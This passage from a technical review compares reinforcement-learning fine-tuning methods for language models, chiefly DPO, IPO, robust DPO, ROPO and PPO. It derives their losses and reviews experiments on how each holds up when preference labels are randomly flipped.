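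A more recent comparison, *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), found a much larger gap. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles about filtering and transforming a range of integers, with an exact checker grading the answers. RFT sampled once from the starting model, taking 192 responses per prompt, while GRPO kept sampling from the current policy. To avoid disadvantaging RFT, Chaudhry tried nine configurations of it on each of three prompt sets, but only one of GRPO. The table shows accuracy on 300 new puzzles, averaged over three runs. The curated set contained only prompts from the mixed set that the starting model solved in some but not all of eight attempts.

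| Method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| RFT, three rounds | Not tested | Not tested | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

The starting model already solved 67.3%, so a single round of RFT barely improved this measure. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. Three rounds of sampling from the current policy closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the curated prompts, or about 30%. That gain is uncertain because running the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

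In this comparison, GRPO beat one particular RFT recipe on one kind of puzzle with one model. RFT kept every correct response without a limit per prompt, so only 595 of the 7,961 responses in the mixed set came from hard prompts. GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems. Its batches also shifted towards harder prompts as the model improved, because prompts the model always solved stopped producing a gradient. A fixed dataset can't adapt in this way. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT sampled again in every iteration, which may be why it came closer to GRPO.

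Chaudhry didn't test RFT with noisy rewards either. The only related run used GRPO with random rewards, which lowered accuracy to 47.7%. There was no matching RFT run, so we can't tell from this result which method is more robust.

The remaining 70% of GRPO's lead reflects several differences combined, including a higher learning rate, 300 rounds of fresh samples instead of three, and learning from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Chaudhry cites experiments by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues that tested the effects of correct and wrong responses separately. Reinforcing only correct responses raised accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Penalising only wrong responses often matched GRPO.

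## Learning directly from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling responses. It therefore avoids gradient noise from sampling, critic errors and the choice of a reward scale. Wrong labels still shift its target exactly as they shift a reward model's. Most of the tests with artificially flipped labels described below compare DPO only with its own variants, so they can't show whether it is more robust to wrong labels than policy-gradient training.

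### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the optimum of the RLHF objective, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. All responses to a prompt share the same $Z$, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Now replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training. Let $\ell(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The reward gap that this policy implies between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ is

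$$g_\theta = \beta\,\big[\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)\big]$$

DPO puts this gap into the usual reward-model loss, $-\log \sigma(g_\theta)$, and minimises that loss over the policy's weights. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the chosen response 148 times as likely ($e^5$) and the rejected one 1/148 as likely. The implied gap is then 1, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

One training step moves the weights along

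$$\beta\,\sigma(-g_\theta)\,\big[\psi(y_c) - \psi(y_r)\big]$$

where $\psi$ is again the score function. RLOO with two responses moves along the same kind of difference, with half the reward gap as its weight. DPO's weight instead depends on how strongly the policy disagrees with the label. It is $0.5\beta$ when the implied gap is zero, $0.05\beta$ when the chosen response leads by three points and $0.95\beta$ when it trails by three. It never exceeds $\beta$, so there is no equivalent of an extreme reward that dominates a batch.

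### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so its gradient estimate varies only with the pairs in each batch. It has no critic whose errors could distort the gradient. It also has no separate reward model whose scores could be too large for the chosen $\beta$, because the preference labels determine the reward gaps.

The optimal policy still depends heavily on $\beta$. If 90% of annotators prefer one response, the optimal policy multiplies its odds over the other by 81 with $\beta = 0.5$ and by 3.5 billion with $\beta = 0.1$. The policy also still learns biases that annotators share, such as a liking for bulleted lists.

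Training on fixed data adds a problem of its own, which Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show with a policy that can give only three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

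$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever $a$ is. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly, although nobody judged the third response. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite in practice. But PPO samples such responses and penalizes them, while DPO trains only on responses in the preference data. In a toy test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

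The loss also permits a related failure, in which the chosen response becomes less likely while the rejected one's probability falls faster. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *Triple Preference Optimization* that chosen responses lost probability even under a variant of DPO with an extra term that trains the model to imitate them.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

The three-response example also shows that when every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling until the rejected response has no probability left. Raising $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because $(b/a)^\beta$ reaches zero only when $b$ does. If each pair has only one label, this affects every pair, because a single label can't show disagreement.

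The gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses can also grow without limit, but once developers stop that growth, the KL penalty is balanced against a finite reward. DPO fits the labels and applies the penalty in a single step, so developers have to limit the gap by stopping the policy's training.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, replaces the loss with $(g_\theta - \tfrac12)^2$, which rises again once the implied gap $g_\theta$ passes one half. If a share $p$ of labels favours one response, a gap of $p - \tfrac12$ minimizes the average loss.

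| Labels that agree | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

With IPO, $\beta$ limits how far even a unanimous pair can move the policy, but 90% and 99% agreement then count almost the same. The gaps also show that a $\beta$ tuned for one method has a quite different effect in the other.

### How flipped labels move the target

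Suppose someone flips each label with probability $\eta$. If a share $P$ of clean labels would favour the first response, the share after flipping is

$$P_\eta = P + (1 - 2P)\,\eta$$

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a fraction $\eta$ of labels is flipped, DPO's optimal policy matches the noisy preference $P - (2P - 1)\eta$, where $P$ is the true probability that the better response is preferred. With $P = 0.9$ and 20% flips, the target becomes $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The implied reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 8 instead of 81. The better response still has the higher implied reward for any $\eta$ below one half.

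A reward model fitted to the same labels has the same shrinkage because it minimises the same loss. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either DPO or RLHF.

IPO's gap shrinks by the factor $1 - 2\eta$ on every pair, from 0.40 to 0.24 in this example. Multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor would restore the original optimum. No single change to $\beta$ can do this for DPO, because its gaps don't all shrink by the same factor.

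All of this describes the optimum with unlimited labels. With one label per pair, a large network can memorise the flipped labels, and DPO's weighting makes this more likely. If the policy correctly favours a response by three points, a flipped label on that pair gets 20 times the weight of a correct one. Liang and colleagues saw signs of memorisation when they trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts with 20% of labels flipped. Its win rate against reference summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three.

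### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, a corrected loss can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write $L_+$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $L_-$ for the loss with the label reversed, and train on

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_+ - \varepsilon\,L_-}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Robust DPO has the same loss, averaged over label flips, as DPO on clean labels. The true label appears with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed one with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average, the terms containing the reversed label's loss cancel, and the true label's loss keeps a coefficient of $((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2)/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$.

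At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the corrected loss is $3L_+ - 2L_-$. Each pair now pushes the policy with a weight of $\sigma(-g_\theta) + 2$, in units of $\beta$, whether its label is right or wrong. Right labels outnumber wrong ones three to two, and subtracting the wrong labels' pushes from the right labels' pushes leaves exactly the clean gradient. But because the weight never drops below 2, each push has to be offset by pushes from other, similar pairs, and the correction can do harm if there are too few of them.

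The drawback is added variance. For a pair with a clear winner and an implied gap of zero, the table gives the average weight in the right direction and its standard deviation, again in units of $\beta$.

| Loss, with 40% of labels flipped | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Robust DPO | 0.50 | 2.45 |

Both columns grow by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 5 here, so the correction doesn't make the gradient any more reliable at the start of training. It does change where training ends. Uncorrected DPO stops increasing the policy's preference for the better response at 60%, an implied gap of only 0.41, while robust DPO continues. Robust DPO removes a bias but adds variance, which has to be offset with larger batches or more labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels,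 or 25 times as many when 40% of labels are flipped. A policy learning from randomly reversed verdicts on right-or-wrong answers needs more samples by the same factor at a success rate of 50%.

The correction can be applied to the reward model's loss as well as to DPO's. This gives a corrected reward model that any policy-gradient method can use. Chowdhury and colleagues call the combination with PPO robust PPO.

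Label smoothing, an older remedy, trains on $(1-\varepsilon)L_+ + \varepsilon L_-$. It prevents extreme gaps but adds to the bias. If 40% of labels are flipped, a unanimous preference appears as 60% in the data, and smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ lowers the target further, to 52%.

The error rate is unknown in real comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values of $\varepsilon$ and got the best results with 0.1. Training Llama-2-7B with robust DPO improved its win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

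Liang and colleagues' own method, ROPO, doesn't require knowing the flip rate. It adds a bounded term, $s = \sigma(-g_\theta)$, to the DPO loss. Reversing a label changes this term from $s$ to $1-s$, so flips at rate $\eta$ change its average from $s$ to $\eta + (1-2\eta)s$, which has the same minimizer. The term tolerates flips because its minimizer doesn't depend on how strongly people agree. On its own, it would therefore train the policy to favor a response with complete certainty even if only 51% of people prefer it.

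Adding the DPO loss softens this, and the combined weight is largest when the policy favors neither response. With the main experiments' settings, the weight drops to a quarter of its maximum when the policy strongly favors the response labeled worse. Partway through training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, then adds new pairs that label the original response as better than one newly sampled from the policy.

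### Tests with flipped labels

Liang and colleagues compared these methods after flipping 20% or 40% of the labels in public datasets. The table shows two of their six combinations of model and data. GPT-4 judged the dialogue models' responses against those of an older OpenAI model, and the summarisers' output against reference summaries. Each cell lists the win rates with no added flips, then with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped.

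| Method | Mistral-7B, dialogue | Llama-2-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6, 86.2, 82.7 | 56.8, 42.4, 35.2 |
| IPO | 88.5, 87.3, 82.9 | 54.2, 50.8, 51.6 |
| Robust DPO | 87.0, 84.5, 83.2 | 54.8, 49.0, 46.0 |
| Label smoothing | 76.3, 63.6, 58.9 | 52.2, 47.4, 43.0 |
| ROPO | 91.1, 88.6, 87.7 | 78.8, 78.0, 79.2 |

With 40% of preference labels flipped, DPO lost 8 points in the first test and 22 in the second, so the flip rate alone predicts the damage poorly. The 8-point loss is approximate because the score without flips, 90.6, comes from a model that other developers trained.

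IPO held up well on summaries with Llama, but with Mistral its score on the same task fell from 62.0% to 45.2%, below DPO's. Bounding the gap therefore does not reliably protect against random flips.

Robust DPO usually lost less performance than DPO, but it didn't come close to its performance on clean data. Liang and colleagues suggest that it works only when the assumed flip rate is exactly right. This is difficult with real datasets because they already contain errors. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would bring the error rate to 44%, and the correct factor would be 8.3 instead of 5.

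ROPO was the most stable method, and it led DPO by 22 points on Llama's summaries even with no added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels contain errors. ROPO's new pairs could also explain part of the lead, since the other methods didn't train on them. When Liang and colleagues added the components one at a time on the Mistral dialogue test, the new loss accounted for 3.7 of the 5 points gained at 40% flips. Discarding pairs added 1.7, and the new pairs slightly lowered the score.

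Two other studies used noise so heavy that the labels no longer favoured the better response. Saeidi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in either half or all of 40,000 pairs. With every pair swapped, DPO's scores on school mathematics and on Arena-Hard fell to zero. This is expected, since DPO was then being trained to prefer the worse response. Their own method, TPO, kept acceptable scores because its loss also trains the model to imitate a third, "gold" response to each prompt, which they left clean. The experiment is good evidence for training the policy to imitate trusted examples, but it doesn't show that TPO learns better from noisy comparisons.

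Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, propose DPO-PRO, which allows for more error in more ambiguous preferences. A judge estimates the probability $q$ that one response is better. Training then uses whichever probability within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$ gives the current policy the highest loss. With $q = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.1$, a policy that already favours the better response trains towards 0.56 instead of 0.70.

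They trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback after mixing each preference with its reverse, which has the same average effect as flipping labels. The table shows win rates against the dataset's chosen responses. DrDPO, an earlier method, guards against errors in the prompts and responses as well as the labels.

| Method | No noise | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
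| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, three settings of $\rho$ | 40.3–43.2% | 33.3–35.2% | 28.0–29.0% |

DPO-PRO did worse than DPO at 30% label noise and better only at 60%, where most labels are wrong and a method does better by learning less from them. These results therefore don't support using DPO-PRO against ordinary label noise.

In the same study, noise sometimes helped. Kim and colleagues also trained the model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme, which decides whom its health workers should call. DPO's average score rose from 5,465 to 5,707 with 30% noise added. The original labels came from a language model and were unreliable, so they think the extra noise may have prevented overfitting. The label-flip formula is consistent with this, since the target gap for a unanimous preference is unlimited without flips but only 0.85 with 30% flips.

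### DPO against PPO on ordinary data

Three comparisons from 2024 tested DPO against policy-gradient methods without adding label noise. They used models that are now old, and their results depend heavily on how well the experimenters tuned each method.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO in dialogue and did so by far more in programming. GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% before training with either method, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. The preference pairs came from the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, so label errors are an unlikely cause of DPO's failure. Learning from fixed data is a more plausible cause.

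An iterative version of DPO, which samples and labels new responses during training, solved 3.2%. It did better on a safety dataset, where it matched PPO's safety rate of over 99% but gave less helpful answers. Sampling new responses keeps the training data close to the policy's own outputs. But a reward model has to label those responses, so training is again exposed to any errors the reward model repeats.

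PPO's success in these experiments depended on controlling its gradient noise. With a batch size of 64 and no advantage normalisation, PPO lowered the Code Llama model's score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same preference data, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and five datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by an average of 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The data mattered more than the method, since DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 depending on the dataset.

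One of those datasets contains votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Ivison and colleagues suspect that these voters prefer more toxic answers, which would bias the labels. The model scored 91.8 for safety before training on this dataset, 67.3 after DPO and 79.4 after PPO. PPO may have followed the bias less closely, but this is only one dataset, and Ivison and colleagues didn't measure how much each method had learned from it.

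Ahmadian and colleagues compared DPO with both RLOO and PPO. DPO won 66.6% of comparisons on summaries, 39.0% on dialogue with Pythia and 61.9% on dialogue with Llama. It was one point behind PPO on summaries but 10 and 30 points ahead in dialogue. RLOO with four responses per prompt beat both in all three tests, so whether DPO beat policy-gradient training in dialogue depended on which policy-gradient method was used. Length may also have affected the judgements, because DPO's dialogue responses with Llama averaged 104 tokens, far more than those of RLOO or PPO.

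More recent theory explains why neither RLHF nor DPO should always win. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It proves that they reach the same result if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it can still find the best available policy for the correct reward. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it doesn't depend on one. When both are limited in equivalent ways, RLHF and DPO tie, and an online version of DPO can beat them.

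With limited data, RLHF can handle label noise better than DPO. This noise is present even when annotators make no mistakes, because Bradley-Terry labels are random. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while an ideal reward model can use this sparsity to reach about $k \log d / n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the second figure is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. The guarantee is weaker for estimators that are practical to compute, and human preferences may not be this sparse.

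### The same flipped labels for both

Of the four studies with artificial noise, only Chowdhury and colleagues' study includes a policy-gradient method. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. After removing near ties, they flipped 40% of the labels and used the same data to train a policy with DPO and a reward model for PPO. The table shows the average true reward, which can't exceed 1.

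| Method | Clean labels | Flipped labels | Flipped, with smoothing | Flipped, with corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The spread of the rewards suggests that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1. That would mean about 12% failed after DPO with flipped labels, compared with 22% after PPO. PPO may have done worse because it samples new responses and can find ones that a badly fitted reward model scores too highly.

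The gap between DPO and PPO is uncertain, because DPO's score moved between 0.72 and 0.93 during training and was below PPO's final result at 400 steps. Correcting the loss improved DPO by 0.11 and PPO by 0.16, both more than the gap between the methods. Conditions were ideal for the correction, because the flips were random and Chowdhury and colleagues knew the rate.

PPO also used more computation than DPO. DPO and the reward model each trained for 1,000 steps in batches of 16 pairs, but PPO then sampled and scored responses for a full pass through the training set. Giving DPO extra passes over the same pairs might not make the comparison fairer, because doing so lowered its win rate in the noisy tests by Liang and colleagues. An online version of DPO could use the additional computation on new pairs, but Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test one.
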